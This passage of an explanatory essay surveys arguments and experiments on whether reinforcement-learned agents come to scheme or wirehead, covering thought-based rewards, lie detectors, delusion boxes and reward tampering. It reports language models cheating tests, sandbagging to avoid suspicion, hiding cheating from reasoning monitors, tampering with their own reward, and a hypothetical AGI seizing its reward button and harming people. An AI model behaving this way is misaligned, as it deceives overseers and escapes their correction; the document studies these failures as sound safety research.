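Byrnes accepted part of this and rewrote the passage. He now grants that assistants might stop an AI of similar ability from going too far down the slope, but he still expects occasional successes to teach it to want more. The arithmetic supports Rohin. If overseers caught at least one in eleven of every kind of lie the agent could distinguish, lying would never be worthwhile in the example, and the value function would learn that. The overseers would have to keep this up as the agent thought of new kinds of lie, and they would need to be trustworthy. Byrnes warns that assistants trained the same way might scheme too.

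Rohin also pointed out that developers base rewards on what an agent did over some limited period, so secretly gathering power should appeal to it only if the power helps it get reward within that period. These periods are currently short, so Rohin thought Byrnes had shown that scheming might happen, not that it was bound to. Byrnes answered that people's plans don't have this limit. His ten-year-old, for example, has a 30-year career plan. This is a good reply for an agent that rates imagined futures with a learned value function, because a future can resemble something good however far off it is, but it is weaker for current language models. Another commenter expected the periods to grow to a year or ten years even for language models, since many of the most valuable tasks take that long.

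MONA, the DeepMind training method, deliberately uses a short time horizon. Developers reward the agent for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's opinion of whether the step is a good idea, so it gains nothing from an unapproved plan whose benefits come later. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks such an agent couldn't do enough. He responds similarly to the suggestion that developers keep an AI too ignorant to scheme. He says this would work, but he doubts that such a limited AI could help protect the world from AIs without the same limits.

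### Simple rules and unfamiliar plans

Learning algorithms often favor simple patterns, but Byrnes doubts that this would lead the agent to learn "follow the rules" instead of the longer "follow the rules except when I won't get caught". Learned values already include exceptions. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, for example, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. Simplicity might determine which rule the agent learned if it had no evidence either way, but this agent would have experience of breaking rules without getting caught.

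*Physics of RL* supports Byrnes's reply with a toy mathematical model comparing agents that think about what will earn reward with agents that earn it without thinking about it. In the model, even if reward-seeking thoughts start out very rare, they come to dominate when training covers a wide enough variety of tasks. The rarer they are at first, the more variety this takes. The result follows from the model's assumptions, so it makes the reply more plausible but doesn't establish how much variety a real agent would need.

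A reader of Byrnes's post thought he had overlooked a standard remedy from statistics. When people pick the option with the highest estimated value, they tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated, and they can correct for this by marking down options they know little about. The reader's rule of thumb for a reward function is

r = μ − 5σ

where μ (mu) is the estimated value of a plan and σ (sigma) is the uncertainty of that estimate. A familiar plan with a μ of 4 and a σ of 0.2 scores 3. A strange plan with a μ of 10 and a σ of 3 scores −5, so the agent leaves it alone. But if a small, safe experiment confirms the estimate of 10 and cuts σ to 0.5, the plan scores 7.5 and the agent can go ahead.

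The proposal answers one of Byrnes's points, that a penalty on unfamiliar behavior would also stop an AI from having original ideas, by giving the agent a reason to investigate them first. It would help against strange plans that exploit errors in a classifier. It would do little about lying, because a successful lie may look to the detector like an ordinary honest answer, with a high μ and a low σ.

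### What language models have done

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are the closest thing to a test of these arguments. Some of that training rewards answers that people like, and some rewards answers that meet a software check, such as code that passes its tests. Byrnes notes that models trained with software checks have often lied and cheated. He doesn't count the lies of OpenAI's o3 model as the failure he fears, because they were obvious and companies know how to train away behavior they can easily see.

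Cheating on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers took a language model that had only learned to predict text, taught it about ways to cheat through specially written documents or instructions, and then trained it on some of the coding tasks that a leading AI company uses in its real training. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also faked good behavior, cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about malicious goals and attempted sabotage, including in the experiment's own code. Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but some of the bad behavior persisted when it worked as an agent.

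This fits Byrnes's claim that small breaches can grow into a broader willingness to do harm. Because the researchers deliberately gave the model its knowledge of cheating, we can't infer from the result how often this would happen by accident.

OpenAI has reported that what it calls metagaming increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. A metagaming model reasons about how people will judge or monitor it even though the task doesn't mention this. OpenAI says metagaming is not harmful in itself but is a prerequisite for getting around monitoring. In the lying example, a metagaming model is estimating p.

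These results carry over only partly to a brain-like AGI. Language models get most of their decent behavior from imitating human text before any reinforcement learning begins. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, is another good place to shape the safety behavior of Google's Gemini models. A brain-like AGI would have neither stage, so a flawed reward function would probably do more harm. Byrnes adds that training on human ratings is too weak to turn a model into a resourceful planner. Running it too long produces a model that writes "bean bean bean bean bean", while a powerful learner with the same flawed reward would pursue strange goals intelligently.

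However, language models are trained on many stories about cheats and rebellious machines, and the experiment's model was also taught about cheating. An agent that started out with no knowledge would have to discover that cheating was possible, and might not associate it with villainy. The evidence from language models therefore shows that gaming and concealment can arise in systems more capable than a boat-racing agent, but not how likely they are in a machine that learns differently.

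### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's remedy is to make the reward also depend on what the agent is thinking. In the lying example, suppose the reward code could recognize when the agent believed it was deceiving someone, and subtracted a penalty c each time. The expected reward for a lie would be 1 − 11p − c. If c is 2, this is negative even when p is 0, because the penalty applies even if no one catches the lie. But a lie that gained 50 would still have a positive expected reward at p = 0, so c has to be large compared with whatever the agent could gain by lying.

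In Byrnes's thought experiment, a supernatural being called Omega starts with a far better offer than the bubble tea for his spouse. On the first day, pressing a button prevents 100,000 people from catching HIV but puts an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for any signal ever to reach us. Byrnes presses it. The offer gets worse each day, and on the tenth day he refuses because the button would vaporize the planet.

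An AI in training goes through a similar series, starting with small, deniable breaches and moving on to worse ones as it gets away with them. Neither Byrnes nor the AI would face any consequences, but he says he would stop because the thought of the aliens' suffering would punish him more with each worse offer. The AI's behavior-based reward function has no counterpart to this punishment, so the AI wouldn't stop.

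On Byrnes's account, the punishment doesn't wear off because the brain mostly stops revising what it has learned about other people's suffering when nobody is present. This protects even aliens who have no faces and talk by gurgling, although the innate detectors for people that he proposes wouldn't respond to them.

Pride may work in a similar way. Byrnes suggests in *Reward Function Design* that people get a little reward from imagining that someone they admire is watching with approval, and that they may do this as often as 10,000 times a day. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud wearing a pair at home alone. If those friends admired honesty, the same reward would favor telling the truth to a stranger who would never check. The effect depends on whom the person admires, so it can also lead people to follow a gang's rules.

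The only evidence the thought experiment provides is one man's report of what he would do. A commenter guessed that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button. The commenter thought most people behave well largely because they need one another and because the police catch offenders, and cited the colonization of Africa and the United Fruit Company's dealings in Latin America as examples of what happens when neither is true. Byrnes agreed with all of this. His existence proof needs only some people who would refuse, but a designer would want far more than a 95% chance that the agent would refuse.

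Other readers doubted that thought-based rewards would hold up in a very capable agent. One compared the problem to walking to work through a passage that smells terrible. Someone who dislikes the smell might take another route, but the dislike gives them no reason not to wear a mask instead. An AI that found deception unpleasant might likewise look for a way to deceive people without the unpleasant feeling. To resist this, it would also have to care about not being deceptive in future. Another reader thought that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" described thought-based rewards too, since an agent might learn to fake whatever inner sign of sincerity its reward function depended on.

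Byrnes partly agreed with the second reader. He thinks thought-based rewards are necessary for a safe agent but not sufficient, and he admits he has struggled to explain exactly why his own argument for scheming doesn't apply to them. He believes part of the answer is the selective learning that keeps compassion from fading.

Whether a reward based on the agent's thoughts helps depends on which thoughts it rewards, and a curiosity reward can make matters worse. Researchers have used curiosity to get agents through Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that earlier agents had failed at. A curiosity reward depends on how new or surprising something is to the agent, which no observer could work out from the agent's behavior alone. But it rewards the agent for learning whether or not anyone wants the thing learned or suffers in the process.

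### Training against a lie detector

A reward that responds to an agent's thoughts needs something that reads them. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the general technique as feeding the output of an interpretability tool back into training. Many alignment researchers regard this as a serious mistake. In item 27 of his *List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he writes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the same case in 2025, calling the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique." He would train a model only on its final output and use tools that examine how it got there only to check whether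 the training had worked.

Google has since described accidentally breaking a rule of this kind. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by how often terms related to cheating appeared in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

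If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably made the model mention cheating less often, but the comparison doesn't show that it caused the extra cheating, which reinforcement learning might have produced anyway.

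Other experiments support this. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch cheating far better than one that sees only its actions, even if the monitor is weaker than the model it watches. When researchers made such a monitor's judgments part of the reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. Under heavier training, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning, so the researchers could no longer rely on the monitor to catch them.

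Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are completely right about language models, unless interpretability tools someday become good enough to catch every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. He defends only a version that he believes the brain uses. In a language model, training on reward can change any part of the network, including the parts that the detector reads. In the brain, he says, beliefs and desires are separate. The world-model learns from its prediction errors, and the value function learns from reward. If a detector reads the world-model and affects the reward, the reward changes what the agent wants but doesn't directly change how the agent represents the facts.

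Suppose deceiving a customer earns a reward of 3, and a detector that reads the world-model subtracts 5 when it recognizes deception. The plan to deceive is then worth −2, so the agent comes to dislike it. In a language model, the same penalty would also push the network to represent deception in a form the detector misses. It wouldn't do this in a brain-like AGI, because only prediction errors can change the world-model, which needs an accurate representation of deception to predict what the customer will do.

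On February 13, 2026, Byrnes added a correction to his post. If the world-model already contains a second way of thinking about deceiving the customer that doesn't set off the detector, a plan that uses it earns the full 3. Nothing in training would create that plan, but if the agent happened to think of it, the reward would make the agent think of it more often. A plan that only partly avoided the detector would also earn more than one that didn't avoid it at all, and the agent could improve on it step by step.

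People may do something similar. Byrnes disagreed with a commenter who suggested that the brain's way of reading feelings might be very robust. He thinks many autistic adults find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming, and learn from early childhood to pay attention to people in ways that avoid triggering it. They still know when someone is angry with them, but knowing it no longer triggers the reaction. This is his own hypothesis, but if it is right, an agent could keep an accurate picture of other people's feelings while its reward function stopped responding to those feelings.

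Google's accident is closer to Yudkowsky's case than to Byrnes's. The penalty could change every part of the model, and written reasoning is an output, more like speech than thought. For a brain-like AGI, a penalty on what it wrote down would be another behavior-based reward, with the same flaw as a penalty for detected lies. A detector that read the world-model directly would avoid that flaw but would still have the problem described in Byrnes's correction. Nobody has built a brain-like agent, so nobody can yet measure how serious that problem is.

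Researchers also disagree about whether to study the technique in language models. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends such research and suggests opponents may fear that leading labs would adopt the results and ruin their own safety tools. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested confining the detector's influence to the parts of a network that hold its desires, using gradient routing, the method that led Turner to revise his estimate. The commenter wasn't sure that such parts exist, or that engineers could create them without making the model less capable.

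Smaller experiments wouldn't need a brain-like AGI. A reader of *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* proposed training simple agents to use some information and ignore other information, as a coding agent should ignore tests it happens to see. Researchers could then add different penalties on the agents' internal activity and record whether each one delayed the misbehavior, prevented it, or had no effect.

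## Whether an agent that understands its reward circuitry would want the signal

Most of the agents described so far gamed their reward by doing something in the world that the reward code responded to, such as telling a lie that nobody caught. An agent could also tamper with the reward machinery itself, for example by overwriting the memory where the reward code stores its result. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect a very advanced agent to do something like it, while Turner argues that training doesn't normally produce agents that want reward. Whether an agent would want to wirehead depends largely on what it uses to rate its plans.

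### Knowing, predicting and wanting

An agent could know which circuit produces its reward, and predict that stimulating that circuit would produce a lot of reward, without wanting to stimulate it. Byrnes uses cocaine as an example. He has never taken it, but he has read how it acts on the brain and is sure it would give him very intense feelings. Even so, he feels almost nothing at the thought of taking it. On his account, the knowledge and the prediction belong to his world-model, while the wanting depends on his value function, which learns mainly from rewards he has received. This would explain why reading about cocaine doesn't make people addicted to it, although taking it can.

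Suppose an agent can make tea, which has a learned value of 1, or stimulate its reward circuit, which it has never tried and which has a value of 0. Its world-model correctly predicts that stimulation would produce a reward of 100. The value function hasn't learned anything from that prediction, so the agent makes tea. Then a fault sets off the circuit once. No further reward follows, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new value of stimulation is

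0 + 0.1 × (100 − 0) = 10

The agent now prefers stimulation to tea. A second stimulation raises the value to 19, and a third raises it to 27.1.

The weak point in this example is the starting value of 0. Stimulation might resemble something the agent already likes, so the agent could value it before trying it. Byrnes thinks that people form a concept of feeling good and come to value it, because the concept is often in their minds when reward arrives. Most people therefore have what he calls a weak wireheading drive, meaning that they want to feel good but also care about other things. If an AGI's concept of reward had gained a value of 2 in the same way, and the thought of stimulation took on three quarters of that value, the agent would rate stimulation at 1.5 and prefer it to tea without having tried it.

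A commenter suggested keeping the reward signal out of the AGI's world-model, so that the AGI would have no concept of the signal to value, but acknowledged that this would stop working once the AGI looked at its own memory while running.

### The delusion box

An agent that rates plans by the reward it predicts will want whichever plan it predicts will bring the most reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analyzed an idealized agent of this kind, which would need unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Ring and Orseau placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change whatever reaches its senses.

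"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers what four agents with different goals would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent that maximizes a reward signal would program the box to show the highest possible reward at every step. An agent with a goal to reach would make the box display whatever observations count as success, and an agent that tries to predict its observations would make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that wants to learn about its environment would not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from signals it has made up.

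For the reward-maximizing agent, Ring and Orseau worked out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let P be that probability, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let r̄ (read "r bar") be the average reward the agent expects without using the box. Trying to use the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes perfect reward in every world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

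P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If ordinary work earns 0.5, the agent turns to the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. If ordinary work earns 0.9, it does so by the time it is 91% sure.

Belief alone is enough to make this agent want the signal, without an accidental first trial. But Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and formed a high enough estimate of P, and they don't explain how a real learner would get that far. They also describe their results as arguments, with proofs only where possible.

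Ring and Orseau then considered agents whose own code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the best strategy for a reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive with its code intact, because once its reward is always at the maximum, only a change to its code can lower it. They point out that, unlike a person on drugs, this agent could still reason and receive information from the world. Byrnes likewise warns against picturing a wireheading AGI as someone in a harmless stupor. Like Cohen's agent with the camera, such an AGI would have a reason to make sure, before it began wireheading, that nobody could stop it.

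### Judging the future by today's reward function

Two agents can predict the future equally well and judge it differently. Everitt and colleagues studied an agent that scores each imagined future with its current reward function, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In their example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with the wrong settings and gets +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them itself by stepping on special squares.

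Suppose the grid has two rocks and one diamond, and the present settings give 1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn 1, delivers all three objects and receives 3 at every step. An agent that judges the same future by its present settings values it at 2 − 1 = 1. It values a future with only the rocks in the goal area at 2, so it has no reason to tamper with the settings.

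This agent still wants rocks because of the designers' mistake. If it foresees that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds, it also has a reason to avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its current settings would always guide its actions, even though the user may change them. This variant doesn't avoid the user or step on the squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

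Whether the agent lacks a motive to tamper depends on several assumptions. The reward function must not directly affect anything outside the agent, and it must score the state of the world without regard to what the function will later become. For the agent that foresees its own later changes, the function's settings must also reveal nothing about how the world will behave. These assumptions can fail. For example, if other agents could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

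*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, who showed that self-modification is harmless when an agent judges futures by its current goals, but dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which judges them by whatever goals it will have at the time. An agent that ignores how modification would change its behavior runs a subtler risk, since it may modify itself out of indifference.

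Even an agent that leaves its reward function alone might feed it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its camera's image, and its present reward function would count them as real because it uses the same camera. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, since it needs to see where it is going. It would have no such reason if the reward function had a separate camera.

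Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, proposed computing the score from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. He gives the example of his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight, which depends on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. An agent built this way would earn nothing for a picture of a diamond if it knew it was a picture. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this requires an accurate model, but says that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, so the proposal depends on solving the grounding problem.

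### Addictive drugs and a paper moon

A brain-like AGI would differ from both of these idealized agents because it would rate plans with a learned value function, which changes with experience and isn't simply a prediction of reward. The AGI would judge the idea of stimulation by its existing standards until it first experienced it, and that experience would change those standards.

Byrnes's main evidence is the many people who refuse addictive drugs. *Reward Function Design* says that opioid addicts who take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, are in effect editing their reward function to agree with their values. These people have already tried opioids, so opioids must have a high learned value for them, but other values can outweigh it. In the tea example, suppose stimulating the circuit means neglecting a friend, which the agent rates at −12. After one accident, the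 plan is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the agent still makes tea. After a second accident, it is worth 19 − 12 = 7, and the agent chooses stimulation. An agent that resists after the first experience may not resist after several, so it has a good reason to avoid the first.

This is reassuring only if the agent's values are good. An agent that edits its own reward function is a problem for the programmer, because it becomes hard to predict what the agent will end up wanting.

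Byrnes has also considered whether an AGI that wanted people to flourish might alter its own mind so that it falsely believed they were flourishing. He thinks it wouldn't. Byrnes thinks the moon is very cool, but if a supervillain threatened to blow it up, he wouldn't make himself believe that "the moon" was a white paper circle taped to his ceiling. He would judge that plan by his present values, and it leads to a future without the real moon.

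A commenter replied that people often pursue a proxy instead of what they value. Some bodybuilders inject synthol, which makes their arms look bigger without building muscle, and people who say they value peace and harmony may only be avoiding arguments they need to have. The commenter added that such mistakes are hard to correct because people judge the correction by the same mistaken standard. Someone who takes a paper circle for the moon will see little reason to protect a huge rock far out of reach.

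Byrnes answered that the commenter was combining different problems. A man who wants enormous, odd-looking arms gets what he wants from synthol, even if the wish is unwise, and people can care about things they will never see. Byrnes's argument is strong against a deliberate plan to deceive oneself, because the plan must appeal to the agent's existing values. It is weaker against gradual self-deception, since people rarely decide to believe something false. An AGI with a human-like sympathy drive could drift into it by looking away from suffering a little at a time.

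Byrnes also accepts that a brain-like AGI would want to wirehead if its value function perfectly matched its reward function. To avoid this, engineers would need to let the value function learn enough to give the AGI its intended desires, but no more. They can't prevent it from learning at all, because it starts out useless.

### A button on the wall

Programmers could also deliberately make an agent want something very close to the signal. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes imagines an AGI whose reward comes from a person pressing a physical button. He expects the AGI to want the button pressed, much as an animal wants another dose of an addictive drug. The programmers could then promise to press it in return for work, such as writing an app or improving a solar cell.

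Byrnes says the AGI would need to experience a few presses of the reward button, though not millions, because telling it about the button wouldn't be enough. He says one delicious meal is enough to make him plan a return to the restaurant, including booking a table and working out which bus to take. The AGI should already understand the world, and it should be able to see the person press the button, so that the sight reliably comes just before the reward. The programmers should turn off its other drives, or make them much weaker than the button, and should build a record of keeping their promises.

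On this account, the agent would want the event it associated with the reward, which needn't be the signal itself. In a related discussion, a commenter suspected that a slightly smarter agent would "turn its gaze slightly closer to the reward itself", from the button to the wire behind it. Byrnes replied that he would like to think he is pretty smart, but he doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs. His reply shows that intelligence alone doesn't make someone want the signal, but not what an agent would want if its other drives had been turned off.

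Another commenter objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better one, so an AGI might stop wanting the button. Byrnes answered that people want to quit because other drives compete with the drug, and the programmers would have removed such drives from the AGI. An AGI that wanted something similar, such as other red buttons, would press them, get no reward and learn from the result.

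Byrnes calls the reward-button plan terrible because the AGI would work for its programmers only until it could brainwash them or seize the button, and it might then wipe out most or all people to stop them from interfering. He can't say exactly what it would do next, but it might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. He thinks a scheme by Nick Bostrom, in which programmers hand out secret numbers that the AI values and destroy the rest if it tries to take them, would be only slightly better than a button on a wall.

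### Electrodes in rats and people

Everitt and colleagues cite James Olds and Peter Milner's experiment, published in 1954, which gave wireheading its name. Rats with an electrode in the brain could press a button to deliver current, and they soon neglected food and sleep to press it. Byrnes describes rats that kept pressing for 24 hours until they collapsed. Everitt and colleagues report similar effects in human patients who had electrodes implanted as medical treatment.

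These cases match the second half of the tea example. The rats knew nothing about reward circuits, and their pressing became compulsive only after they had felt the current, so the experiments can't show whether an animal that understood the circuit would seek out its first stimulation. Ordinary life offers a little evidence, since millions of people know that drugs or electrodes can produce intense pleasure and have never sought either. But drugs are illegal and dangerous, and brain surgery is hard to obtain, so these obstacles may explain their restraint as much as their values do.

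An animal may press a button repeatedly without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish wanting, which makes an animal pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food, but they still show the facial expressions of enjoyment when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Electrical brain stimulation can make rats eat much more without appearing to enjoy the food more.

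The distinction between wanting and liking separates two routes to wireheading. Someone who has never tried a drug may seek it because they expect to like it, which requires a concept of pleasure that they already value. Someone who has tried it may want it more each time while enjoying it less. The update rule is closer to wanting, because a reward signal raises the value of whatever led to it. An AGI could therefore become attached to stimulating its reward circuitry without feeling any pleasure.

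### Agents that could set their own reward

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when small game-playing agents can interfere with their own reward. The agents had three needs that grew over time, somewhat like hunger, and were rewarded for relieving them. Their task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Seeing something new, picking up an object and opening the door each relieved a need. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero.

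The agents could have earned more reward by solving the puzzle. Each of the three needs started at 0.5, and Metoyer measured total need by adding their squares, so the total started at 0.75 (3 × 0.25). Because the agents were rewarded for reducing that total, relief could earn them at most 0.75 per game. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, added another 0.98. The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and then finish the puzzle. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and confirmed that in each, some way of solving the puzzle gave more than 0.75.

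The agents' choices stayed close to random, which suggests that the easy reward kept them from learning the task. This is poor evidence of anything like a craving. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored learning in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3 of 20. Because the agents began by trying actions more or less at random, they would have found the reset almost immediately. Neither they nor the rats are evidence about an agent that understands such an action before trying it.

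In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let two small language models grade their own answers and rewarded them based on those grades. When the models summarized news articles, their grades rose to about 0.95, while accuracy by an outside measure stayed at about 0.05. A model trained directly on the outside measure reached about 0.20. Models whose grades did not affect their reward overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for models whose grades did. Overconfidence therefore explains much of the inflation, and the link to reward explains roughly the remaining 0.37.

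Africa and Ting also proved that manipulating the grade is the best strategy if it always earns the maximum and honest work always earns less. If the maximum is 1 and honest work earns at most 0.8, each honest step earns at least 0.2 less than manipulation. Real agents may not follow the best strategy, however. On arithmetic, one model inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its answers right. Neither model had to understand what a reward was, because 500 rounds of training reinforced high grades whenever the models gave them.

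### Models that reason about their graders

More capable language models can learn how a reward works by reading about it, so they are a better test case for agents that haven't yet tried a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

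A version from early in training broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also favored the grader's supposed preferences more on average, though the evidence for an increase was mixed on some tests.

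This result seems to conflict with Byrnes's cocaine example, because the models changed their behavior after only reading about what earned reward. One explanation is that long training had already rewarded them for working out what a grader would reward. They could then apply that habit to new information about the grader, much as an agent that already values the concept of reward could be drawn to a circuit it has never stimulated. Højmark and colleagues found further support in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted that model's choices by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

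Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 tracked which training environments were easier to cheat in, and that weakening the model's internal representation of the grader lowered the reward it earned. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

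A model that does what its grader rewards wouldn't necessarily seize control of the grader. Its goal may be approval itself, or it may seek approval to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue another goal later. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model would behave the same way while a grader monitored them.

An earlier experiment came closer to wireheading. Metoyer cites Denison and colleagues, who found in 2024 that after training in environments they could game, language models occasionally tampered with their own reward, even though training had never rewarded them for tampering. Unlike a new brain-like AGI, though, these models had already read about reward and cheating.

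## Whether editing the reward code changes what the agent already values

An agent that chooses by its learned values may not want the reward signal, even if it understands the circuitry that produces it. For the same reason, it may keep acting as before when programmers rewrite the reward code. The edit doesn't directly change the value function, which the agent learned from the old rewards. Under the update rule from the solar-cell laboratory, a value estimate changes only when the agent acts and receives a new reward.

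Suppose the code used to give the solar-cell agent a reward of 1 for running its furnace overnight, so the agent values doing this at 1. The programmers decide that it is dangerous and change the reward to −1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no further reward afterwards, the next overnight run lowers the value to

1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.8

The next five runs lower the value to 0.62, 0.46, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.06, and the seventh lowers it to −0.04. If leaving the furnace off is worth 0, the agent runs the furnace overnight seven more times before stopping.

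The values of earlier steps take longer to change. Suppose the agent has to book the furnace first, and booking gives no reward by itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, booking starts with a value of 0.9. After the seven runs, its value is still about 0.63, because each update moves it only a tenth of the way toward a target that is still falling. For a while, the agent would book the furnace and then leave it off.

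The opposite edit may have no effect. Suppose the old code punished the agent for interrupting the staff with questions, so it values asking at −1. The programmers now want it to ask, so they change the reward to 1. But the agent values staying quiet at 0, so it never asks and never receives the new reward. If the programmers made it ask seven times, the value of asking would rise to 0.04 and the agent would keep asking on its own. If it asked only by chance, once in every 200 decisions, seven tries would take about 1,400 decisions on average.

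### Rats that suddenly needed salt

Some changes in an animal's motivation seem to happen without this lag. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats to avoid a metal lever. Whenever the lever came out of the wall, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. After at least 50 squirts, the rats turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage, which they had never experienced.

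The next day, the lever came out without any salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had only found that water disgusting, so the update rule would not have made them like the lever. They treated a second lever, which predicted sugar, as they had before, and still ignored a third that predicted nothing, so the drugs hadn't just made levers in general more exciting. Days later, when the rats' salt levels were normal again, the first lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

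Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) compares the Dead Sea salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to contradict it. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food. When the researchers tested the rats thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty favored the lever.

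Byrnes explains the difference with the short-term predictors that he thinks connect learned concepts to innate reactions. When the salt lever appeared, a predictor signaled that salt was about to arrive. The steering subsystem already had a rule that salt is good when the body is short of it, so the same signal now produced a reward instead of disgust. The injections changed an input to that rule, which made the lever attractive. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. Byrnes thinks that predictors of this kind fade over even a few seconds of delay or distraction, so the rats' decision depended on a value function that had learned only about hunger.

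One of Dickinson and Balleine's findings supports this. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he came close to the stalls.

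Byrnes acknowledges that the rats may instead have been slightly short of salt earlier in their lives and learned from that, though he thinks this less likely. In January 2026 he added that some bodily predictions, at least in people, seem to extend further into the future than the watermelon story suggests. It is also unclear which brain pathway carries the effect. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation, left rats' appetite for salt intact.

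If Byrnes is right, how fast an edit works depends on what the edited line takes as input. An edit to a line that scores results, like the furnace rule, has no effect until there are new results to score, whereas an edit to a line that scores the agent's thoughts can take effect the next time the agent has the thought. In his simplified sympathy rule, r = f × a × p, suppose the agent treats someone as an enemy, so f is −1. If a is 0.8 and the enemy's p is −0.5, thinking about the enemy's distress gives a reward of 0.4. If programmers change f to 1, the same thought immediately gives −0.4. The value function would still need several such thoughts to catch up, but the agent wouldn't have to harm anyone to learn.

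### Drugs that change what people want

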